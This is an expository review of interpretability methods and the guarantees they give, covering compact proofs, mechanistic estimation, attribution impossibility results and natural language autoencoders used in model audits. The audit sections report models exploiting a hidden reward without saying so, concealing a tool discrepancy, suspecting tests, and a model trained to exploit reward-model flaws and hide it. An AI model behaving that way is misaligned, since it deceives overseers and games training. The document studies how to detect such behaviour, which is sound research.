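In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed that knowing how a network solves its task can make a proof of its accuracy much shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs is one way to prove its accuracy, and it requires no knowledge of how the model works.

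The researchers found that the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. Because the head's output is a weighted average of what it reads, they could prove that checking sequences with at most three different values was enough. If a model correctly handles (10, 10, 50, 30), (20, 20, 50, 30) and the other simplified versions of (10, 20, 50, 30), it must also handle the original correctly. This proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input.

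Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, for instance by treating attention as if it depended only on the size of the number being read. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check the simplified sequences | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Combine worst cases carefully | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
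| Combine worst cases less carefully | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Use crude bounds on some of the errors | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

The models are the same in every row. The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to assume the worst case for anything it does not cover. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, with y between 0 and 10. The two always cancel, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately has to allow for a total as low as −10.

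Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation in which the unexplained parts take the most harmful values possible, instead of zeros or averages. An incomplete or mistaken explanation therefore gives a weak guarantee but never a false one, so the guarantee can be used to grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this because they measure both accuracy and simplicity. In the experiment, guarantees from proofs of the same type tended to be stronger for models that fitted the simplified description of attention more closely. The relationship was loose, though. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, it accounted for 41% of the variation.

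Small errors are the main obstacle. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the head's weight matrices separately, the worst possible error in the matrices' product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that for networks with many layers, there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

A guarantee of average accuracy is also weaker than a guarantee for each input, even though the proof covers all of them. An accuracy of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers. Sequences that begin with 7, 7 make up only 0.02% of the inputs, so a model could fail on every one of them and still have a proof of 99.9% accuracy.

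Researchers have since produced useful bounds for transformers trained on modular addition (which works like adding hours on a clock) and related mathematical operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), more detailed explanations again gave better bounds, but people had to write the proofs by hand. The paper proposes building proofs from sparse crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but have features that span several layers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes both compact proofs and certified circuits as limited to small models because they are hard to scale to modern transformers.

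*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves something narrower about a transformer. It turns observations about attention on a single input into certificates that cover a bounded set of small changes to that input. The certificates concern which tokens receive the most attention, how much goes to the relevant evidence, and how widely attention is spread. The method encloses all the activations that the changes could produce in a geometric shape, and uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Without this constraint, if two weights each ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, the method would have to include the impossible case where both are 0.6. Such a certificate can establish that a head keeps attending to a word, but not that the word determines the answer.

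### Estimates that do not rely on sampling

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might deal with the build-up of errors by estimating what typically happens instead of proving what must happen. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their work, works mainly on such estimates. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

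*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example from number theory. Each number up to 2³⁰ has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average value. If 60 of 100 random numbers have the value +1, sampling gives an estimate of (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2. A mechanistic estimate presumes that the values cancel out, so it counts only the surplus of 20 in the sample and divides it by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000002. ARC's position is that if this presumption is wrong, there is a structural reason, which someone could find and add to the estimate.

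The same idea works for a neuron that outputs max(0, z), where z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, whereas the average of 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to whole networks. The method tracks the means of the activations at each layer, how the activations vary together and, in versions that need more compute, how far their distribution departs from normal.

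For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method had errors around 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same computation when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method's advantage was especially large for rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, whereas that many samples would usually include no such event.

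An auditor looking for rare triggers would want this, but these networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs. The theoretical guarantee concerns the average error over random networks, so it does not cover any particular trained model. Training adds structure that the method does not account for. In the worst case, it might be impossible to work out a network's algorithm efficiently from its weights, so ARC plans to monitor the structure as it forms during training.

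Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, acknowledges in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can yet analyse how GPT-5.6 works well enough to predict how often it solves simple mathematics problems. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Mechanistic estimation is still a research programme, and auditors cannot yet use it on language models.

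### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Proofs can also show that a method's result does not support a certain conclusion. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values. A method is complete if the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if inputs that don't interact get the same scores they would get separately.

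Suppose two models each take one input, x, with a current value of 2 and a baseline of 0. Model A computes x/2. Model B's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 1, then falls by 0.5 for each further unit of x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so a complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in x from 2 raises model A's output and lowers model B's, so nobody could predict the direction of the change from the score.

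Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any test that uses an input's score to choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the current value. If sensitivity and specificity are the test's success rates in the hardest case of each kind, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The theorem requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood of interest and a model class flexible enough to contain functions like A and B. Most neural networks are flexible enough.

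The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so attribution scores could still work well on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on trained networks, using eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to that input. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

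Integrated gradients does worse here than plain gradients, the method it was meant to improve on, because the gradients at x = 2 are +0.5 for model A and −0.5 for model B, which distinguishes the two. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably answer this kind of question for small enough changes to the input. For larger changes, they recommend running the model several times. For example, at x = 2.1, model A gives 1.05 and model B gives 0.95.

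Later impossibility results cover inputs that carry almost the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, if a model receives a person's height in both centimetres and inches, two equally accurate versions of the model might rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to both versions has to change between them, a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about at least one, and a ranking that leaves the two inputs unordered is incomplete. The result matters most to someone who wants a ranking to survive retraining, since an auditor of one fixed model doesn't need that stability. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for groups of correlated inputs and shows that scoring whole groups can avoid it.

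### The right inputs and the right property

A proof covers exactly the inputs specified in its statement. The regions in the vision experiments contain images that look nearly identical to the original, but a photograph of the same traffic sign from another angle would be far outside them. Choosing a region is harder for language models, because a slightly altered token vector usually does not match any word, while changing one real word can move the input far from the original. A certificate for small changes around one harmful request would therefore not cover the same request in different words, or with a secret trigger added. Checking every prompt is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

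ARC's estimates require a description of the inputs a model will receive, and for real users that description has to come from samples. ARC considers this acceptable because nothing has shaped the world's data to deceive examiners, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. This is reasonable for ordinary use but less so for attackers, who choose prompts because they differ from what examiners have seen.

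The proved property can also differ from the one an auditor cares about. For the image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues certified only the score of the correct class. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a stop sign 5.0 for "stop sign" and 3.0 for "speed limit", and the circuit gives it 4.9 and 6.0. The circuit is within 0.1 of the model on the certified score, but it misclassifies the stop sign as a speed limit sign. Certifying the difference between the two scores would have ruled this out.

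Many of the properties that alignment audits investigate have no known formula. A proof about deception would need a mathematical function that measures how deceptive an output is, and researchers would probably have to use a substitute, such as the score of a trained classifier. A proof that a circuit reproduces that score would be no evidence that the classifier detects deception. ARC's plan also depends on a well-defined function for scoring a model's behaviour, and its researchers have spent little time on that function recently.

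## A full example of classifying methods that describe activations in words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in ordinary English. This makes them hard to classify, because readers can easily mistake a fluent sentence about a model for a finding about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, and other researchers have since tested it in enough ways to fill in several guarantee records.

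### How the method works

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with an activation inserted where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average of

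‖h − AR(z)‖².

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). They divide this error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract that ratio from 1. If an NLA's error is 30% of the error from guessing the average, its FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error. This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the verbaliser's output became garbled while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both models on summaries of text passages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after being asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to this style. For three Claude models,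 the FVE was 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

Other decoders learn to answer questions about activations. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains on questions whose answers researchers already know, for example because a system prompt set the model's topic. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) explains that activation oracles also train on yes-or-no classification and on predicting the words before or after an activation. These methods suit an auditor who already has a specific question, but the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by about 10%, and one oracle explained a reply about bypassing electronic locks with a made-up story about memorable brand names.

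### Classifying NLAs by ancestry and by object

Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA is trained to reconstruct activations, but it uses English text in place of learned features. Its ability to write that text comes from language models. Both origins suggest faults to check for, since an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from units that the model does not use, and a language model can write convincing falsehoods. Relying on language models also takes a lot of compute, because a user has to train two of them and then generate about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

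An NLA explains one activation, at one layer and one token, so classifying by object puts it with linear probes and activation oracles. This is a useful reminder that the choice of layer matters, but it doesn't show what a given sentence in the NLA's description is about. The same description may contain a claim about the prompt, a prediction of the next word and a claim about what the model intends, and these need very different evidence.

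### What good reconstruction establishes

A high FVE shows that the text carries information about the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a high score supports only the part of a description that identifies the activation. Suppose a description states that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second claim would leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false account of the model's purpose could leave it unchanged too.

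Denamganaï proves a more general version of this point. If someone swaps "rewarded" and "penalised" in everything the verbaliser writes, and makes the reconstructor swap them back before it starts, every reconstruction and its score stay the same, but a human reader gets the wrong meaning. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof doesn't rule out that better reconstruction usually goes with truer text in practice.

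An experiment that Denamganaï cites suggests that it need not. Researchers trained one NLA starting from the usual summaries and another starting from deliberately implausible ones. The second reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the first, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the first. Both percentages are low, so a reader couldn't trust even the first NLA's text without checking it.

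*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests individual claims by changing each one to a false alternative and measuring whether reconstruction gets worse. For an NLA trained on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a clear difference. The test misses some claims that do matter, so Dingeto treats 2% as a lower bound. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.6. Their NLA described a text about Korean historical records correctly in outline but named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they concerned themes rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

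A reader might still be able to use such text to separate true accounts from false ones. Denamganaï gave a language model an NLA's description of a conversation and asked it to choose between a true account and up to eight versions with one or two details changed. On Qwen, it scored 0.615, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.563 with a description of some other conversation, because the wording of the accounts gave something away. The right description therefore closed only

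(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) ≈ 12%

of the gap to a perfect score. The figure was about 25% for Gemma, an open model from Google, and over 90% when the judge read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from.

These tests concern facts that anyone could check in the transcript. NLAs would be more useful if they revealed something the transcript doesn't, and some evidence suggests they can. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify, for example, the native language of an essay's writer. It usually did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay. But reconstruction did not reliably predict this kind of usefulness. Later in training, the descriptions became less informative about a book's historical period even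 as reconstruction continued to improve. A short final training stage that rewarded true claims made the descriptions considerably more accurate.

An auditor who reads a description without any follow-up experiment can therefore fill in the record like this:

| Entry | Reading one NLA description |
|---|---|
| Claim | The text carries information about this activation |
| Kind of causal evidence | Association |
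| Closeness of match | An average FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 for the Claude NLAs; no score for individual sentences |
| Rival explanations excluded | The text is unrelated to the activation. Still open: particular sentences are false; the model does not use the information |
| Inputs covered | Text similar to the text used to measure the FVE, at the same layer |
| Assumptions | The average score applies to this activation; words mean the same to the reader as to the reconstructor |

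The last two entries can fail. The NLA trained in *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) had an FVE of 0.63 on web pages and chats but only 0.30 on a model's written reasoning, which auditors often want to understand. Applying an NLA to a modified model may be less of a problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

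The two halves of an NLA could develop a private code in which words don't have their usual meanings. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small synthetic examples. The reconstructor relied on false wording that an independently trained reconstructor could not use. In the Claude NLAs, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. Paraphrasing wouldn't detect a consistent swap of meanings, because it would preserve the swap.

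### Whether the model used what the text describes

A true description can be about something that had no effect on the output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked models survey questions with and without some form of pressure, such as a user's stated preference for option C. Sood then used a simple classifier to predict three things from the NLA's descriptions: the direction of the pressure, the model's answer, and whether the pressure had changed that answer. In one set of tests on Qwen, the AUROCs were 0.814, 0.992 and 0.601 respectively, where 0.5 is chance. Using the answer alone to predict whether the pressure had changed it gave 0.616, so the descriptions added nothing to that prediction.

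The information was sometimes present in the activations. When the pressure was a claim that most people had chosen some option, a linear probe scored 0.859 and the descriptions scored 0.577. The probe had an advantage because Sood trained it for this question, but its score shows that the verbaliser left out something it could have reported. Missing information therefore doesn't explain Sood's result, though it may explain why none of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements helped on a similar test with their model. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

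Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An AI agent tried to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with NLA descriptions or an activation oracle than with the transcript alone. Where an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly named the cause for only 0.6% of the claims. The tools could only read activations in this test, so the result does not apply to experiments that also change them.

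### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA as a tool for intervention. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line included the reward for even numbers.

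The researchers edited this text so that even numbers brought a penalty. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text).

They averaged Δ over five descriptions and added a multiple of the average to the model's activation at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than with a random vector, and still always answered with a number. Its answers changed from even to odd although the edit did not mention odd numbers, which is more impressive than steering the model towards a word.

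The experiment moves the record from association to intervention, but only for the claim that adding this vector at this token makes odd answers more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also take the result as evidence that the text captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model might respond to the added vector as it would to a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The activation would then affect the choice, but it could represent the instructions or a tendency towards some output rather than a belief. The random-vector control doesn't rule this out. A useful further control would be to edit the text to say that odd numbers are penalised, which should not produce more odd answers.

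Successful steering is also weak evidence that the original description was accurate. Vitenko edited descriptions of 35 points where a model was about to doubt its reasoning, replacing the predicted doubt with a continuation of the solution. The resulting vector shortened answers to school mathematics problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Yet the descriptions came from the NLA that reconstructed reasoning poorly, and one of its descriptions quoted a sentence that was not in the text. Vitenko did not test whether hand-written text would have worked as well.

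The reward experiment covers very few inputs. Small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

### Three findings from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

During the audit, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the responses in the original language. They later found such data, which confirmed their prediction without relying on the NLA. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the behaviour.

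In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how internal features affect an output, also showed features for "ends in 91" that were active before the tool returned its result and outweighed that result. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

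The third finding, that the model suspected it was being tested, is the hardest to confirm. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, although the model never mentioned it, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became more frequent when researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing, and tended to become less frequent when the prompts were more realistic. This is good evidence that the measure responds to some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that the difference could be the artificial style of the prompts, and that the model may have no belief about being tested. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, and in both the user was designing evaluations, so the topic alone may be enough to trigger it.

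### An automated audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to an AI auditor. The auditor examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor succeeded if it found this common motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic, when the auditor had no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one.

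This result supports the claim that the tool makes such an auditor more likely to succeed, but not that any particular description is accurate. The result also depended on knowledge that a real auditor might lack, because the researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the reward models. Because the auditor failed at least 85% of the time, finding nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

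The table gives the records for three of these uses.

| Entry | Reward edit | Rigged calculator | Automated audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The added vector makes odd answers more likely | The model relied on its own earlier answer more than on the tool | The NLA helps this auditor find this motive |
| Kind of causal evidence | Intervention on the model | Association, plus gradient estimates of effects | Intervention on the auditor's tools |
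| Closeness of match | Not measured for the description | Two methods agree on the main steps | Not measured for individual descriptions |
| Rival explanations excluded | A random disturbance would do the same. Still open: the vector acts like a new instruction | The NLA invented the earlier answer. Still open: errors in the gradient estimates | The auditor would do as well without an NLA. Still open: success depends on the chosen layer |
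| Inputs covered | One artificial prompt | One transcript | One model with a planted motive |
| Assumptions | The sampling settings stay the same | The features reflect the model's own computation | The grader recognises a correct answer |

Auditors still use NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing mention that NLAs were used during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and revealed apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. Šekrst and Geld want reports of such findings to separate the words that identify an activation from claims about what it does. To check such a claim, an auditor would edit it and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the auditor marks the claim as unverified. Otherwise, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour matches the claim.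 Dingeto's results suggest that most specific claims would fail at the first step.

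## Comparing the three schemes on the same methods

The table sorts eight uses of interpretability methods by ancestry, object and causal rung. The rung represents the whole guarantee here because the other entries in a guarantee record depend even more on the particular experiment.

| Use | Ancestry | Object | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Probes | Direction or feature | 1 (association) |
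| Steering vector | Probes | Direction or feature | 2 (intervention) |
| Input saliency | Input gradients | Input | 1 |
| Attribution patching | Input gradients | Component | 2 |
| Activation patching | Patching | Component | 2 |
| Causal scrubbing | Patching | Component | 3 (counterfactual) |
| Labelling SAE features | Sparse coding | Direction or feature | 1 |
| Ablating SAE features | Sparse coding | Direction or feature | 2 |

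Sorting by ancestry gives four pairs. Attribution patching goes with saliency because its equation comes from gradient methods, and causal scrubbing goes with activation patching because both replace activations with ones from other runs. Sorting by object puts saliency in a group by itself, the three patching methods in a second group, and the four uses that concern directions or features in a third. The rung assignments follow the codebook of Joshi and colleagues, except for attribution patching, which they do not list. It is on rung two because it estimates the effect of an intervention.

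Uses with the same ancestry are all on different rungs. Joshi and colleagues describe a case where this difference matters. A linear probe can read parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information that such probes rely on hardly affected BERT's language modelling performance.

### How much the groupings agree

The Rand index measures how similar two groupings of the same items are. It is the share of all pairs of items on which the groupings agree, either because both put the pair together or because both separate it. Since even random groupings agree on many pairs, statisticians usually prefer the adjusted Rand index, which *Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015) gives as

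(index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index).

A score of 1 means the groupings are identical. A score of 0 is the average expected from shuffling the items at random among groups of the same sizes, and a negative score means less agreement than that. *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size* (Chacón and Rastrojo, 2020) proves that the score can never fall below −0.5 and that the lower limit depends on the number of groups. For four groups compared with three, as with ancestry and rung, the limit is about −0.36.

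To calculate the score, it is enough to count the pairs that both groupings put together. Eight uses form 28 pairs. Ancestry puts 4 of them together and object puts 9 together, so chance would give an overlap of 4 × 9/28, or about 1.29. The maximum in the formula is the average of 4 and 9, which is 6.5. The actual overlap is 3, because only saliency and attribution patching share an ancestry but not an object. The score is therefore

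(3 − 1.29) / (6.5 − 1.29) ≈ 0.33.

| Schemes compared | Pairs together in both | Expected by chance | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry and object | 3 | 1.29 | 0.33 |
| Object and rung | 3 | 2.89 | 0.02 |
| Ancestry and rung | 0 | 1.29 | −0.25 |

The object and rung schemes both happen to divide the eight uses into groups of one, three and four. With groups of those sizes, the score against ancestry must lie between −0.25 and 0.33, so object has the highest possible score and rung the lowest. Rung's score of −0.25 is still unremarkable, because assigning the same rungs to the eight uses at random would produce it about 23% of the time.

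The result also depends on two debatable placements. Causal scrubbing arguably belongs on rung two, and moving it there changes the score for ancestry and rung from −0.25 to about −0.13. Attribution patching could be moved to rung one, because a gradient only estimates what an intervention would do, and that change alone gives −0.05. Making both changes gives 0.05.

A bigger limitation is that the eight uses are illustrative and were deliberately chosen to include contrasting uses of related methods, so the scores cannot be used as estimates for the field as a whole. Replacing the steering vector with a second kind of probe would raise the −0.25 score to −0.05. But the probe and the steering vector are enough to show that a use's ancestry and object do not determine its rung.

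### Applying the four tests

The tests from systematics were prediction, agreement, survival under new evidence and the treatment of hybrids. To test prediction, we can try to use each scheme to predict whether a method has a fitting step, in which the user derives a direction or trains a second network from many examples. Four of the eight uses have one (the probe, the steering vector and both SAE uses), so always giving the same answer would be right half the time. Predicting from the other member of the ancestral pair is right for all eight. Predicting from the other members of the object group is right for seven and impossible for saliency, which is alone in its group.

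Predictions based on rung are much worse. They are wrong for five uses and undecided for the other three. On rung two, for example, two uses have a fitting step and two do not, so each use differs from two of the other three, and the majority gives the wrong prediction.

Rung would be much better at predicting whether researchers changed the model, and would be wrong only for attribution patching. But this is almost guaranteed, because the rungs are largely defined by whether researchers intervened. A fairer test would withhold a later result. For example, an auditor might identify a feature as the cause of a behaviour, and the tester could ask whether removing that feature stopped the behaviour on new prompts.

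The evidence on agreement is patchy. Language models' ratings of published claims agreed fairly well on what rung an experiment was on, but less well on the wording of the claims. Speith and Søgaard both found that taxonomies of explainable AI put the same method in different classes. People could also disagree about ancestry, because attribution patching has two parent methods. If a second person grouped it with activation patching, the score for ancestry and object would rise from 0.33 to 0.63.

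Classification by ancestry is the most stable when new evidence arrives, because discovering a flaw in a method does not change where the method came from. Classification by object is nearly as stable. The rung of a past experiment should not change much either, since it depends on what the researchers did, but other parts of the guarantee can change a lot.

Sorting by guarantee handles many hybrids well because it classifies each use of a method. A researcher who finds a feature with an SAE and then ablates it has two results, each with its own record. Attribution patching is still awkward to classify because it estimates the effect of an intervention without performing it. A researcher can note this in the record, but it would be lost if the method were only assigned a single rung.

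### Objections to sorting by guarantee

Someone who looks up activation patching in a catalogue wants to know what it can show, which depends on the experiment. Copying a component's activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a normal run tests whether the behaviour depends on the component. The two experiments support different claims, although the method, its ancestry and its object are the same.

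Joshi and colleagues also point out that a feature may seem to represent honesty on one set of contrasting texts and something else on another. If the honest texts in the first set were also more formal, nobody could tell from that set whether the feature tracked honesty or formality. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat the label as belonging to the feature and the set of examples together.

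This objection rules out any list that gives each method one permanent guarantee. It is less damaging to a classification of uses, and people who rely on an audit always rely on particular uses. But classifying uses requires reading each experiment, whereas a method's ancestry has to be worked out only once.

Guarantees are also hard to rank. One is clearly stronger than another only if it is at least as good on every entry of the record and better on at least one. Suppose a probe detects deception in 100,000 varied conversations, while a patching experiment changes deceptive answers on 50 prompts from a single template. The patching evidence is on a higher rung, but the probe covers more inputs, so neither guarantee is stronger overall. This makes the ranking a partial order, meaning that some pairs can't be ranked. Even a single entry can be impossible to rank, as when one guarantee covers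 film reviews and another covers emails, since neither range of inputs contains the other.

Anyone who sorts guarantees into a few ranked classes therefore has to decide how much more coverage should move a guarantee up one class. People with different needs will decide differently, and readers who see only the class will not know what was decided. This seems a good reason not to reduce the record to one overall grade.

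Auditors can often do without a ranking by setting a minimum for each entry and checking whether a record meets it. Joshi and colleagues propose such minimums for how precisely a method must identify a model's internal variables. Sorting inputs into two classes requires only a description of the activations in which a flat boundary can still separate the classes. Steering requires the right subspace for a concept, and editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual variables. Joshi and colleagues list the weakest requirements that work in practice as an open question.

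Another objection is that a method's guarantees change when someone finds a flaw in it. For example, after Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on randomised networks, an existing saliency map supported a much weaker conclusion, even though the map, the model and the method had not changed.

This is a nuisance for someone maintaining a catalogue, but a classification that stayed the same would be worse for someone relying on the map. Franz's advice about species names also applies here, since a dated record that names the tests behind it lets readers see whether a later discovery affects it. Such a discovery would not change most of the record, because what the researchers did and measured stays the same. The rival explanations and the assumptions are the entries most likely to need revision.

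### Recording all three facets

A catalogue can use all three schemes at once. In 1933 the Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan published a way of classifying books by several separate aspects, or facets, including subject, place and time. Online shops use the same idea when they let customers filter shoes by size and colour. Each item has a value for every facet, so nobody has to put one facet at the top of a hierarchy.

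The table of eight uses is already a small faceted catalogue. An auditor who lacks the resources to train an SAE can exclude the sparse coding line. If the auditor also wants to examine components and needs evidence from rung two, activation patching and attribution patching remain. The auditor could then check the ancestry of both methods and see that attribution patching inherits the problem of misleading gradients from saliency maps.

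The probe and the steering vector show that no single facet determines the others, so recording them all avoids the redundancy Søgaard criticized in some taxonomies. A more practical worry is that people will fill in the easy facets and neglect the guarantee. A catalogue could reduce this risk by showing a rung only with a link to the experiment behind it.

Facets also don't help a writer decide which one to mention when there is room for only one. Readers can conclude much more from "Suppressing this feature reduced refusals on 200 test prompts" than from "We used a sparse autoencoder", which takes up about the same space but only identifies the method behind the finding.

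### How medicine grades evidence

Medical researchers have long used a classification that starts from the type of study and then adjusts the rating. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely adopted way to rate the certainty of evidence in systematic reviews, according to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*. It has four levels, from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low because patients who received a treatment may differ from those who did not in ways that statistical adjustment misses.

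Reviewers then adjust the rating. Schünemann and Higgins list five grounds for lowering it: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains when to raise the rating of good non-randomised evidence. Reviewers consider raising it one level if a treatment or exposure more than doubles or more than halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold in either direction, because modelling studies found that hidden differences between groups are unlikely to produce effects this large. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, so this evidence would move from low to moderate.

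A response that grows with the dose can also raise the rating, but it can mislead. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. The cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. Similarly, if a steering vector mixes politeness with agreement, a larger dose increases both, and a smooth curve does not show which of them changed the model's answers.

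GRADE also faced the problem that the same evidence can be more reliable for one use than for another. Reviewers rate certainty separately for each outcome, as *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains, so a single trial can contribute to several different ratings. In an example from Guyatt and colleagues, knowing which patients received the treatment can distort staff's judgement of subjective outcomes but hardly affects a count of deaths.

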